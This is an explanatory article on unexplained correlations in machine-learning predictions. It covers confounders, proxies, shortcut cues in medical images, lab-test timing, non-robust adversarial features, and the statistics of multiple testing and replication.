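# Acting on correlations that nobody can explain: unexplained predictors in automated decisions

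## What is an unexplained correlation?

An unexplained correlation is a pattern that predicts an outcome even though specialists currently have no supported explanation for why it does. Hospitals, lenders, insurers and employers can encounter such patterns when they use machine learning, in which a computer uses records of past cases to derive a rule for predicting new ones. The computer can test far more combinations of facts than a person would think to try. Some combinations that predict well match nothing specialists know, and someone then has to decide whether to act on them.

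Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, illustrate the problem with a thought experiment based on a real model that predicted how patients with pneumonia would fare. The model had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk, which anyone who knows a little about the two diseases could see was wrong. They then imagine that the model had given weight to skin cancer instead. Asthma and pneumonia both affect breathing, which gives a doctor something to reason from, but skin cancer has no such obvious link to pneumonia. They argue that it would be a mistake to dismiss the finding as a quirk of the data, even though no expert could explain it. When the weight first appears in the model, nobody can tell whether it reflects an error, such as a clerk entering the wrong codes, or a fact that medicine has missed, such as a treatment for skin cancer that changes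 how the lungs respond to infection.

### How a model learns from data

*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) explains the procedure for readers without a technical background. A feature is a measured item that a model uses to predict, such as the words in an email, a patient's blood tests or a borrower's payment record. Each past case also has a label, which is the known answer (spam or not spam, died or survived, repaid or defaulted). The designers choose the features, the labels and the general form of the rule, such as a weighted sum of the features or a large set of if-then branches. A learning algorithm then chooses the rule itself by searching among rules of that form for one whose outputs agree well with the labels. So the imagined hospital's model can use skin cancer as a predictor even if nobody there suspected it was relevant,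 as long as it is a column in the patient records and improves the fit.

The algorithm picks up correlations. Two things correlate when one occurs more often, or less often, when the other is present. If 10 in 100 pneumonia patients die overall, but 15 in 100 of those who also have skin cancer die, then skin cancer correlates with death among pneumonia patients. A correlation can be useful even if the feature does not cause the outcome. A home pregnancy test works by measuring a single feature, the level of certain hormones in urine, although those hormones do not cause pregnancy. Scantamburlo and colleagues compare it with an imaginary test that looks for phrases such as "morning sickness" in a person's email. That test might work passably in the general population but fail entirely on medical students, who have other reasons to write about morning sickness.

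Some correlations come from a third factor. Suppose that hospital patients who receive a visit from a chaplain die more often than those who do not, because severely ill patients are more likely both to be visited and to die. Severity is then a confounder, a factor that affects both the feature (the visit) and the outcome (death) and so makes them correlate. A model could still use the visits to predict deaths, even though stopping the visits would not prevent any.

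A proxy is a feature that predicts an outcome because it stands in for something else. In 2017, police in Durham, England, launched the Harm Assessment Risk Tool to forecast reoffending. One of its 34 features sorts offenders' postcodes by the social and demographic make-up of the area. Anything this feature adds to the forecast comes from standing in for the circumstances of the people who live there.

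A rule that fits past cases may rely partly on coincidences in them. In a small batch of emails, some combination of words will separate the spam from the rest by chance. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training, called held-out data, and test the model on them. A good result on this test is a reliable sign of good results later only if there are many held-out cases, the developers did not use them in training, and future cases come from the same source in the same way. A filter that caught spam in 1995 could meet the first two conditions and still fail on spam from 2017.

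The usual measure of a model's success is the area under the curve, or AUC. Many models produce a score, and somebody sets the threshold above which the score triggers action. To compare models before choosing a threshold, engineers plot the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged at every possible threshold, and take the area under that curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two patients who died had risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who survived had scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient who died has the higher score in five of the six possible pairings of a death with a survivor, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC describes the whole model, a hospital cannot learn from it whether the weight on skin cancer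 improves the ranking or whether the model ranks patients well in spite of it.

### Secret, inscrutable, nonintuitive

People who complain that nobody can explain an automated decision may mean different things. Sometimes the model is secret. A company may hide that it exists, or admit to it but keep its workings private, to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming it. Selbst and Barocas point out that this secrecy has little to do with machine learning, since firms have always been able to keep their reasons to themselves.

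An inscrutable model is too complex for a person to understand even after full disclosure. Selbst and Barocas test for this by asking whether someone can work out in their head what output a given input will produce. That is easiest when the output changes at a steady rate as a feature changes, always moves in the same direction, never jumps, and depends on few variables. They quote a 1980 description of a real credit-scoring system that broke all of these conditions. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had stayed between six months and a year and five months got 30, and those between a year and a half and three years and five months got 27. The score stayed below 39 until an applicant had lived at the same address for seven and a half years. A patient person could memorise the points for that one feature, but could not predict the output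 of a model with dozens of such features, all interacting.

Anyone can look up the 39 points in that table, but doing so doesn't show why somebody who moved in last month should be a better risk than somebody who has stayed three years. Selbst and Barocas call such a rule nonintuitive. It may be short, public and clear, and people still have no idea why it should hold. A usable description of the rules is the remedy for an inscrutable model, but a nonintuitive one also requires an explanation of why the rules are what they are, which no description can supply.

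One clear example comes from Cornerstone OnDemand, a company that sells recruitment software. It analysed data on about 50,000 people who had taken its online job assessment and then found work, mostly in customer service and sales. According to Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015), those who took the test in a browser that had not come with their computer stayed in their jobs about 15 percent longer than those who used Safari or Internet Explorer. They also performed better, and the figures were roughly the same for Mac and PC users. An employer could turn this into a simple rule of preferring applicants who installed their own browser. The rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't explain why someone's browser would be related to how long they stay in a call centre job.

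Michael Housman, the company's chief analytics officer, said that the company had found nothing in its research to suggest causality. His theory was that people who install a browser are informed consumers who make active choices. This is plausible, but he offered no test of it. One could just as easily suppose that more of the other applicants were using library computers, where they could not install anything, and that their lives were less settled in general. Neither explanation is supported, so the correlation remains unexplained.

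The word "supported" matters because people readily make up explanations. Selbst and Barocas discuss a well-known image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. While writing about it from memory, they disagreed about which animal was in the snow. They concluded that the explanation would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

The lack of an explanation for a correlation does little to show that the correlation is illegitimate. For example, a hiring model might favour applicants with a certain taste in music, which correlates with both job performance and race. The model may be using music as a proxy for race, or musical taste may reflect an unmeasured trait that also affects how well people work. Selbst and Barocas argue that demanding a familiar explanation before accepting a pattern would rule out results of the second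 kind, which are strange but legitimate. They add that demanding a causal explanation would not make the results familiar, since the causes of human behaviour can be as odd as any correlation.

In a footnote they explain why they write "nonintuitive" rather than "unintuitive" or "counterintuitive". An unintuitive result is one that people would not expect but easily understand once somebody explains it. For example, Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* describes a classifier that counted the word "welcome" as evidence that a web page had adult content. Adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. A counterintuitive result is the opposite of what people expect, as with asthma and pneumonia. A nonintuitive result, such as the weight on skin cancer, is one about which people have no intuition either way. An unexplained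 correlation can be counterintuitive or nonintuitive, and it stops being unexplained when somebody finds the reason and supports it. People may therefore learn only later whether a baffling result was merely unintuitive.

### The user, the system and reality

When a prediction clashes with what a specialist believes, the clash itself doesn't show which of the two to trust. Research on decision support, meaning software that advises managers, helps explain why. In *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems*, Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2006) examined why marketing managers think poorly of software that improves their decisions. They compared three models: the manager's mental model of which factors matter and how much, the model inside the software, and the unknown true model, which generates events and which people observe only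 in part and after the fact. For example, a firm that chooses customers for a mailing might look at how recently, how often and how much each has bought. The manager weights those factors by experience, the software weights them by statistics, and the true model determines how customers respond. There is a gap between each pair of models.

Kayande and colleagues assume that the software is close to the truth and much better than the manager. Disagreements would then be mostly the manager's mistake, so they designed feedback to persuade managers to agree with the software. The assumption is reasonable for mailings, where a firm can count the orders that come back, but it is in doubt when the software relies on an unexplained correlation.

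Martens and Provost write that even when a model does much better than its users overall, the user is still right and the model wrong in plenty of cases, so an explanation can just as well lead developers to correct the model. They warn that the user's view of the world differs from reality too, so developers who adjust a model to suit a user may move it further from the truth.

Suppose a doctor gives skin cancer no weight in judging a pneumonia patient's risk of death, while the model adds five percentage points for it. The true figure might be zero, in which case the doctor is right, or five, in which case the model is right, or minus three, in which case both are wrong. Because they differ by five points, at least one of them must be off by at least two and a half, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The doctor's zero reflects only that the doctor never had a reason to think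 about skin cancer. An objection to the asthma finding deserves more weight because it draws on knowledge of the lungs.

Agreement between a user and a system is no safer a guide, because both can be wrong in the same way. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied laypeople playing an investment game and property professionals estimating apartment prices. Explanations of a system's predictions changed how people weighed information, but confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes, let misconceptions persist. Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, note that even what an organisation accepts as the facts of its field is open to debate and can turn out to be false, including the labels from which a model learned.

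So when a user and a system conflict, somebody has to look at the world and answer three questions. Is the pattern real, or did chance or the way people collected the records produce it? If it is real, will acting on it help? If acting on it would help, may a hospital, a lender or an employer use it on people? A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. The weight on skin cancer might hold up in every hospital in the country, and a doctor might still not know what to do for the patient. Cornerstone's clients did not consider browsers when they hired because, Housman said, that would seem too intrusive. That objection would stand even if the 15 percent were real and the rule worked.

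## Where do predictive features that nobody can explain come from?

If skin cancer predicts death from pneumonia in a hospital's records and nobody knows why, there are at least six possible reasons. They differ in whether the pattern will hold for other patients. The table below applies each reason to this example. The details are invented, except for the last row, which Selbst and Barocas suggested.

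| Source of the pattern | How skin cancer could come to predict death | Would the pattern hold in new data? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A few more skin cancer patients than usual happened to die that year. | No. It should vanish even among new patients at the same hospital. |
| Shortcut in data collection | Some of the records came from a cancer clinic that kept better track of deaths. | Only in records that people collect in the same way. |
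| Trace of what an institution did | Doctors examined the skin only of patients who stayed for weeks, and these were the sickest. | Only where doctors have the same habit, and only until they change it. |
| Proxy for a social trait | Skin cancer stands in for a life of outdoor work and poor access to care. | As long as the trait goes with both skin cancer and death, which may differ between countries and decades. |
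| Unknown common cause | An unmeasured weakness of the immune system makes people prone to both. | Usually, if the weakness is also common among the new patients. |
| Undiscovered mechanism | A treatment for skin cancer changes how the lungs respond to infection. | Usually, wherever doctors use that treatment. |

A pattern can have several of these sources at once. Chance is the easiest to rule out. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* warns that image-recognition networks can find patterns in large datasets made entirely of random numbers. How often this happens depends on how many patterns the computer tries. Testing on enough held-out data exposes most of these chance patterns. Patterns from the other five sources can pass that test, because the held-out cases come from the same clinics, doctors and patients as the training cases.

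### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) wanted to show how easily a model can predict something it should not be able to predict. They trained a simple, standard image-recognition network to tell from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used over 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease. The network reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

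These AUCs describe only how well the model ranks patients, so they are not accuracy rates of 73 and 63 percent. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, and it depends on how common the trait is. If 80 in 100 patients drink beer, guessing that everybody does gives an accuracy of 80 percent but an AUC of only 0.5.

Both scores are still well above guessing, and the researchers traced them to several confounders that leave marks in the images. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a statement from the researchers' institution, Dartmouth Health, gives differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site as examples. The network could also learn to tell the year an X-ray was taken.

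Suppose that 40 percent of patients at one clinic avoid beans, compared with 20 percent at another clinic of the same size. A model that recognised only the clinic would predict bean avoidance with an AUC of about 0.62, counting ties as half a success. That is almost the score that the researchers got for beans, and it requires no information about the patients' knees.

Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that when the researchers corrected for the manufacturer of the machine or the clinical site, the models picked up other patterns. The researchers caution that their experiment with years shows only that the cue is available. A network that can learn to recognise the year doesn't necessarily use it when trained to predict beer drinking.

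The idea that beer drinking shows in the knee is implausible, so the result clearly needed another explanation. If the researchers had predicted heart attacks instead, the same cues might have produced the same AUC of 0.73, and readers could have mistaken the result for evidence of a link between knees and hearts. Hill and colleagues conclude that claims to have found new medical information in images should have to meet a higher standard of proof.

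Shortcuts also turn up in models that are supposed to find disease. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts, mentions models that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so a model that looks for drains will find patients who have already been treated and may miss those who need treatment. The paper also cites a case in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly. *RoentMod*, a paper on chest X-rays, gives the example of the small markers that show which side of the patient is the left. These markers can differ between an intensive care unit and an outpatient clinic, and so can the share of patients who are seriously ill.

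A shortcut of this kind may fail as soon as a hospital buys a new scanner. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough. This protects them against patterns that hold only elsewhere, but the models can still learn shortcuts from the hospital's own data, and testing on held-out data from the same hospital won't reveal them.

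### When the doctor ordered the test

Medical records mix facts about patients with facts about what doctors did. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how much the facts about what doctors did can predict. The study covered 272 kinds of laboratory test and 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year. For each kind of test, two models tried to predict whether a patient would be alive three years later. One used the test result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. The other ignored the result and used the hour and day of the week when the doctor ordered the test, and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. Both models also used age, sex and race.

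Agniel and colleagues found 174 kinds of test for which the result or the timing improved on a prediction of survival from age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of them (68 percent). For readmission within 30 days, timing was the better predictor for 56 of 70 kinds of test.

The white blood cell count, which doctors use to look for infection among other things, shows how this can happen. Patients with a normal count from a test at 4 am were more likely to die within three years than patients with an abnormal count from a test at 4 pm, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Three-year survival was 85.4 percent for patients with a normal count at 4 am, compared with 91.4 percent for those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm and 93.0 percent for those with an abnormally low one.

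The gap between tests predicts survival in the same way, because a doctor who repeats a test within a day is usually worried about something. Patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous one had a survival rate of 78.9 percent, while those with an abnormal count at least a year after their previous one had a rate above 95 percent.

For 233 of the 272 kinds of test, merely having the test ordered was associated with survival. Patients who had the test were usually less likely to survive, but for 22 kinds they were more likely to. These included cholesterol tests, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

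Unlike the knee shortcuts, these patterns contain information about the patient's health. A doctor who orders a blood count at 4 am has examined the patient and heard the complaint, so the time of the order reflects some of the doctor's judgement even if nobody wrote it down. Researchers can use that time as a rough measure of how ill people were. It is less useful to the doctor at the bedside, who gains little from a prediction based on a doctor already being worried.

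Such patterns also depend on local routine. If a hospital started drawing blood from every inpatient at 4 am, the hour of the test would be a much weaker sign of who was in danger. Agniel and colleagues warn that a survival model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied it, and that developers would have to update such models as routines change. They also could not fully separate routine from biology. Whether the patient was an inpatient explained only part of the link between the hour and survival, and some substances in the blood do rise and fall over the day.

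This information is hard to keep out of a model. A developer may leave out the time stamps, but the gaps in the record still show which tests the doctor thought worth ordering. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports that its main model still had partial access to the pattern of who had been tested for what, even though a separate model had filled in the missing laboratory values before training.

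### Race in medical images

The most thorough search for the source of an unexplained pattern concerns race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict from scans whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists widely believe this is almost impossible for a person. The models reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. In external validation, models trained on chest X-rays from one source and tested on those from another still scored at least 0.91 for every group.

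The researchers then tested possible explanations, first by trying to predict race from each suspected cause without the image. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55. Breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 when combined with age, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnosis and build together gave at most 0.65, while the models that used the images scored above 0.95.

They also tested whether the models relied on bone density, which is higher on average in Black patients, by removing the brightest parts of each X-ray, where bone shows up. The AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95, although some bone may have survived the procedure. The models did equally well on patients with no sign of disease. Training on images with an equal distribution of diseases gave a much lower AUC of 0.75, so disease may have contributed something, although 0.75 is still far above guessing.

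Next, Gichoya and colleagues degraded the images to find out where the information was. Covering any one of nine squares made little difference, and the models usually did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. Reducing the resolution lowered the AUC, but the models still did better than guessing on images of 4 by 4 pixels. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. The models could also predict race from images filtered to remove broad shapes and keep only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

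The article's summary states that the models were not relying on proxies. The experiments support only the researchers' later, narrower claim that they could not find any particular cue that explained the result. The researchers acknowledge that a combination of cues might account for part of it. They also argue that a pattern that holds across hospitals is unlikely to come from local differences in how staff take the images. But hospitals in the same country can share habits. If staff across the country tend to X-ray one group of patients in a different position, the resulting pattern will pass external validation at every hospital there.

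In 2024 William Lotter published an analysis of acquisition parameters, the technical settings and positions that staff use when they take an X-ray. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that he found these parameters to be major contributors to models' recognition of race, especially the view, which is the direction from which the X-rays pass through the body. Lotter also found that correcting for such factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, where a model wrongly passes ill patients as healthy more often in some racial groups than in others. Differences in how X-rays are taken therefore explain part of how models recognise race, without any appeal to biology.

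Brightness may be another part of the explanation. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) gave a model only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, instead of the image itself, and it could still identify race. That would help to explain why masking one part of the body or another had so little effect, but not why the shades differ.

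Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used an automated system to describe in words the differences between two large sets of X-rays, one that a classifier had confidently labelled as White and one it had confidently labelled as Asian. Many of the differences concerned medical devices, such as the exact position of a breathing tube, which depends more on a hospital's practice than on anatomy. The Asian set also contained more images that looked normal. This evidence does not fully support their conclusion that race prediction rests largely on non-biological confounders. The system's top answer was right only 47 percent of the time on their own benchmark, and the classifier may not have used the differences that the system found.

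Other kinds of medical data pose the same puzzle. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that models could predict race accurately from MRI scans of the heart, even after the researchers had removed the heart from the images. The models did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart, and the cues seemed to lie in fat under the skin and in image artefacts. *Bias in vital signs* reports that models could learn race or ethnicity from measurements such as blood pressure. Some devices, such as the clip that measures oxygen through a fingertip, give different readings on different skin colours, so the researchers repeated the test with only those measurements that staff take inside the body. The AUC was still 0.64. They could not determine why, but they suggest that a patient's race or ethnicity may affect whether doctors choose to take such measurements.

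A model that can learn to recognise race doesn't necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen describe work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in models trained to detect disease in chest X-rays as in a network trained only on everyday photographs. This suggests the disease models had learned to use race very little, if at all.

Sutariya and Petersen's experiment suggests that developers can remove some of the information about race with little effect on disease prediction. The researchers trained models to predict disease from chest X-rays, then tested how well race could be predicted from the features those models had extracted. On images from a different hospital, cropping to the lungs reduced the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for disease hardly changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. But cropping did not reduce the AUC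 for race on images from the original hospital.

Models may also treat racial groups differently without having learned anything about race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared many chest X-ray models that used different encoders, the part of a model that turns an image into numbers. In nearly all of them, false alarm rates differed between racial groups. The typical gap was about 9 percentage points, and it was similar for an untrained encoder with random settings. In the models that the researchers trained themselves, AUC, which measures how well a model ranks ill people above healthy ones, did not differ significantly between groups. However, using the same alarm threshold for everyone led to a higher false alarm rate in some groups than in others.

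### Patterns that people cannot see

Some unexplained features may be real properties of the thing in the picture that are too faint or complicated for people to notice. Gichoya and colleagues mention earlier models that predicted sex, age, high blood pressure and smoking from photographs of the retina. Blood pressure and smoking could plausibly leave marks in the eye that doctors have never learned to recognize.

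The best-known argument that such features are common comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a model gets them wrong, for instance by calling a dog a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alteration often changes a pattern that people cannot see but that helps to tell cats from dogs. Many researchers had taken such errors for a malfunction.

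Suppose a model has to sort pictures into cats, labelled +1, and dogs, labelled −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any rule that turns a picture into a number, scaled to average zero over all the pictures. A feature is useful if the number multiplied by the label is positive on average. It is robustly useful if this is still true after an opponent makes the most damaging allowed change to each picture. For example, a feature that averages +0.2 on cats and −0.2 on dogs is useful. But if an invisible change can shift it by 0.5, an opponent can bring its average on cats down to −0.3, so that it indicates the wrong animal. The feature is therefore useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a model only for being right, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a non-robust feature that predicts equally well.

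To show that these features exist, they built a training set of pictures that look wrongly labelled to a person. They took a picture of a dog, for example, and picked another label at random, such as "cat". They altered the picture invisibly until an existing model classified it as a cat, then stored it under that label. A new model trained on these pictures did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations had been meaningless, the new model should have learned nothing useful, so it must have picked up something from them that also occurs in real pictures of cats.

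They also did the reverse, building a training set that kept mainly the robust features. Models trained on it were much harder to fool. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on these results, they were also less accurate on normal pictures, as one would expect if the invisible features had helped models classify them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers who force a model's explanations to look sensible to people may hide features the model relies on.

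Several researchers have objected. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations had carried faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's ear. He calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy. This weakens the evidence from the experiment with random labels, but Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version in which the old label determined the new one, so that, for example, every dog was relabelled as a cat. A model that relied on visible features in that version would learn to call real dogs cats and fail the test. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) cites the result as evidence that models can learn non-robust features even when the visible ones are misleading.

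In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one particular model and correspond to nothing in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these exist. Their claim requires only that some adversarial examples involve useful features, so a model's unexplained response could reflect either a useful feature or a quirk of that model. The patterns are not always completely invisible to people. The philosophical paper describes experiments in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give them, and did better than chance for most of the images.

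A more serious problem is that the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. The experiments therefore rule out chance, but they can't show whether a pattern comes from the cats themselves or from how people photographed and stored the pictures. The knee X-ray models would have passed this kind of test too.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) offer some evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the patterns are closer to shortcuts. They tested non-robust features with other training methods, including some in which a network learns without labels by filling in missing parts of pictures. The non-robust features that had worked well in ordinary training with labels were of little use there, while robust features remained useful across methods. If the invisible patterns were as much a part of a cat as its ears, we would expect them to be useful to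 those networks too.

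## How likely is a surprising correlation to be real?

When nobody can explain a pattern, people deciding whether to believe it have to rely on numbers: how many patterns the computer tried, how many tests this one has passed, and how plausible it was at the start. These numbers can rule out coincidence, but they are much less useful for determining whether the pattern reflects a fact about patients or a quirk in how a hospital keeps its records.

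### Searching until something turns up

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Unrelated quantities have a true correlation of 0, but in a sample of n cases the measured correlation typically differs from 0 by about 1/√n, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 cases.

This applies to a single feature. A computer that tries many unrelated features and keeps the best one will find a stronger correlation by chance, because the largest of m random draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations from the centre (ln is the natural logarithm). The largest chance correlation among m unrelated features is therefore about √(2 ln m / n). With 10,000 features and 1,000 people, this comes to √(18.4 / 1,000), or about 0.14. A single unrelated feature picked in advance would show a correlation that strong less than once in 50,000 tries,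 but a search through 10,000 unrelated features will find one roughly that strong every time.

*Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (Zhang, 2015) derives a more exact limit, √(1 − m^(−2/(n−2))), which chance correlations very rarely exceed when m and n are large. For the same example, the limit is 0.135. It holds no matter how the features relate to each other, as long as the outcome follows a bell curve.

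The number of people matters far more than the number of features. Searching 100,000 features instead of 10,000 raises the largest correlation expected by chance only from 0.14 to 0.15, while having 10,000 people instead of 1,000 lowers it to 0.04. Cornerstone had data on about 50,000 people, so luck is a poor explanation for its finding about browsers. But a larger sample doesn't remove a confounder, so the sample size doesn't count against the theory about library computers.

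In small samples, combinations of unrelated features can closely match a quantity by chance. Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, simulated 60 cases with 800 or 6,400 unrelated features. Zhang's formula puts the limit on the best single feature's correlation at 0.45 with 800 features and 0.51 with 6,400. When Fan, Han and Liu searched for the best combination of four of the 6,400 features, the result was practically indistinguishable from the quantity they were trying to match. They warn that if that quantity were the activity of a gene that causes a disease, researchers could not tell it from four irrelevant genes.

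Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, found the same problem in real data. Using gene activity data from 90 people, they tried to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. A standard method picked 25 of these, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the gene's measured activity. They then estimated how well the best 25 measurements would do if none were related to the gene. Chance alone would usually have produced a correlation above 0.92. The method's correlation exceeded nine in ten chance results only when it picked just two or three measurements.

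This standard is strict, and a pattern that fails it may still be real. Fan, Shao and Zhou also simulated data in which four of 400 features mattered. With 100 cases, the fitted model failed to beat chance in 40 to 70 percent of runs, depending on how strongly the features were correlated with each other. With 160 cases, it failed in 3 to 20 percent.

Held-out data provide a simpler check on such coincidences. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach*, predicted the values of American homes from 150 variables. One of their models was a random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. It accounted for 85 percent of the variation in values among the 10,000 homes in the training data, but only 45.5 percent among the 41,808 held-out homes. Much of what it had learned was coincidence, but the real patterns it had found still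 let it predict the held-out values better than ordinary regression, which accounted for 41.7 percent.

### From a positive test to a probability

When a feature passes a statistical test, the probability that its correlation with the outcome is real depends on three things. The prior probability is how likely the correlation was to be real before the test. The test's power is the chance that a real correlation passes. The false positive rate is the chance that an unrelated feature passes by luck, which researchers set with a threshold, usually 0.05.

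If one in 1,000 of a million candidate features is related to the outcome, then 1,000 are real and 999,000 are not. A test with a power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05 passes 800 of the real features and 5 percent of the others, or 49,950. A feature that passes therefore has a probability of 800 / 50,750 of being real, or about 1.6 percent. The next rows of the table show what happens if researchers test the features that passed again on new, independent data.

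| Positive tests in a row | Real patterns left | False patterns left | Probability that a survivor is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 640 | 2,498 | 20% |
| 3 | 512 | 125 | 80% |

As a formula, the probability after one positive test is

power × prior / (power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior)).

Repeated updates are easier with the likelihood ratio, which is the power divided by the threshold. The ratio is how many times more often a real pattern passes the test than a false one, here 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. Each positive test multiplies the odds that the pattern is real by 16, so odds of 1 to 999 become 16 to 999 after one positive test, 256 to 999 after two, and 4,096 to 999 after three, which is a probability of about 80 percent.

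*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applied this reasoning to medical research. One of its examples is a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which perhaps ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With a power of 0.6 and a significance threshold of 0.05, a variant that barely passes the test becomes 12 times as likely to affect the risk, but that probability rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000.

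The usual remedy for such a search is a stricter threshold. At 0.05, a search through 10,000 unrelated features yields about 500 false positives. Dividing the threshold by the number of features, to get 0.000005, keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent. If the sample is large enough to keep the power at 0.8, the likelihood ratio rises from 16 to 160,000, and one positive test raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to more than 99 percent. In a smaller sample, the same threshold would reject most of the real patterns too. Many geneticists therefore use methods that allow some false positives but limit their share of the findings.

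Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree with Ioannidis that the probability of a claim depends on much more than whether it passed a significance test. But they call his argument partly circular, because his model limits even the best studies to modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answers that his formulas work with any significance threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had only just passed the usual threshold. The dispute matters little to somebody assessing one pattern, who can use the actual strength of the result, but it matters more for Ioannidis's claim that most published research findings are false.

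The prior also varies widely between fields. Perhaps one gene variant in 10,000 affects schizophrenia, but in the hospital records that Agniel and colleagues studied, merely whether a test was ordered was correlated with survival for most kinds of laboratory test. A new item picked from hospital records will probably correlate with death at least slightly, so coincidence is a smaller worry there than the other sources of unexplained patterns.

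### When repeating the test does not help

The table assumes three tests and three successes, but failures also change the odds. A real pattern fails the test 20 percent of the time and a false one 95 percent of the time, so each failure multiplies the odds that the pattern is real by 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. If researchers ran ten tests and three were positive, the probability would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 13,000. Anyone who heard only about the three successes would calculate a probability of 80 percent.

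Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, calculated how repeated replication raises the probability that a finding is true, but warned that their calculation leaves out selective reporting. They cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied three or more times were consistently replicated.

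Repeated tests add little evidence if they all share the same flaw, even when every result is reported. Suppose the prior is still 1 in 1,000, but the other 999 patterns are shortcuts, like the cues that let a model guess who drinks beer from a knee X-ray. Suppose also that every test uses new patients from the same hospital. The shortcut is in their records too, so it passes each test almost as often as a fact about the patients would, say 78 percent of the time rather than 80. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.78, or about 1.03. Three positive tests then raise the probability from 0.100 percent to only 0.108 percent, whereas three independent tests raised it to 80 percent when the other patterns were due to chance.

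Suppose researchers instead test the pattern at a hospital with different scanners and routines, where a shortcut passes only 10 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so passing one test there raises the odds about as much as passing 80 tests at the first hospital. In practice, the 80 tests would raise the odds even less, because a shortcut that has passed once at a hospital will probably keep passing there. A different hospital helps only if its staff do not share the habit that produced the shortcut.

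More data cannot solve this problem. Ioannidis defines bias broadly, as anything in the design, data, analysis or reporting that produces findings where there should be none. Let R be the prior odds that a correlation is real, and u the share of would-be negative results that bias turns into positive ones. Even in a study large enough to eliminate chance errors, the probability that a positive result is real cannot exceed R / (R + u). With prior odds of 1 to 999 and a u of 0.1, that limit is about 1 percent.

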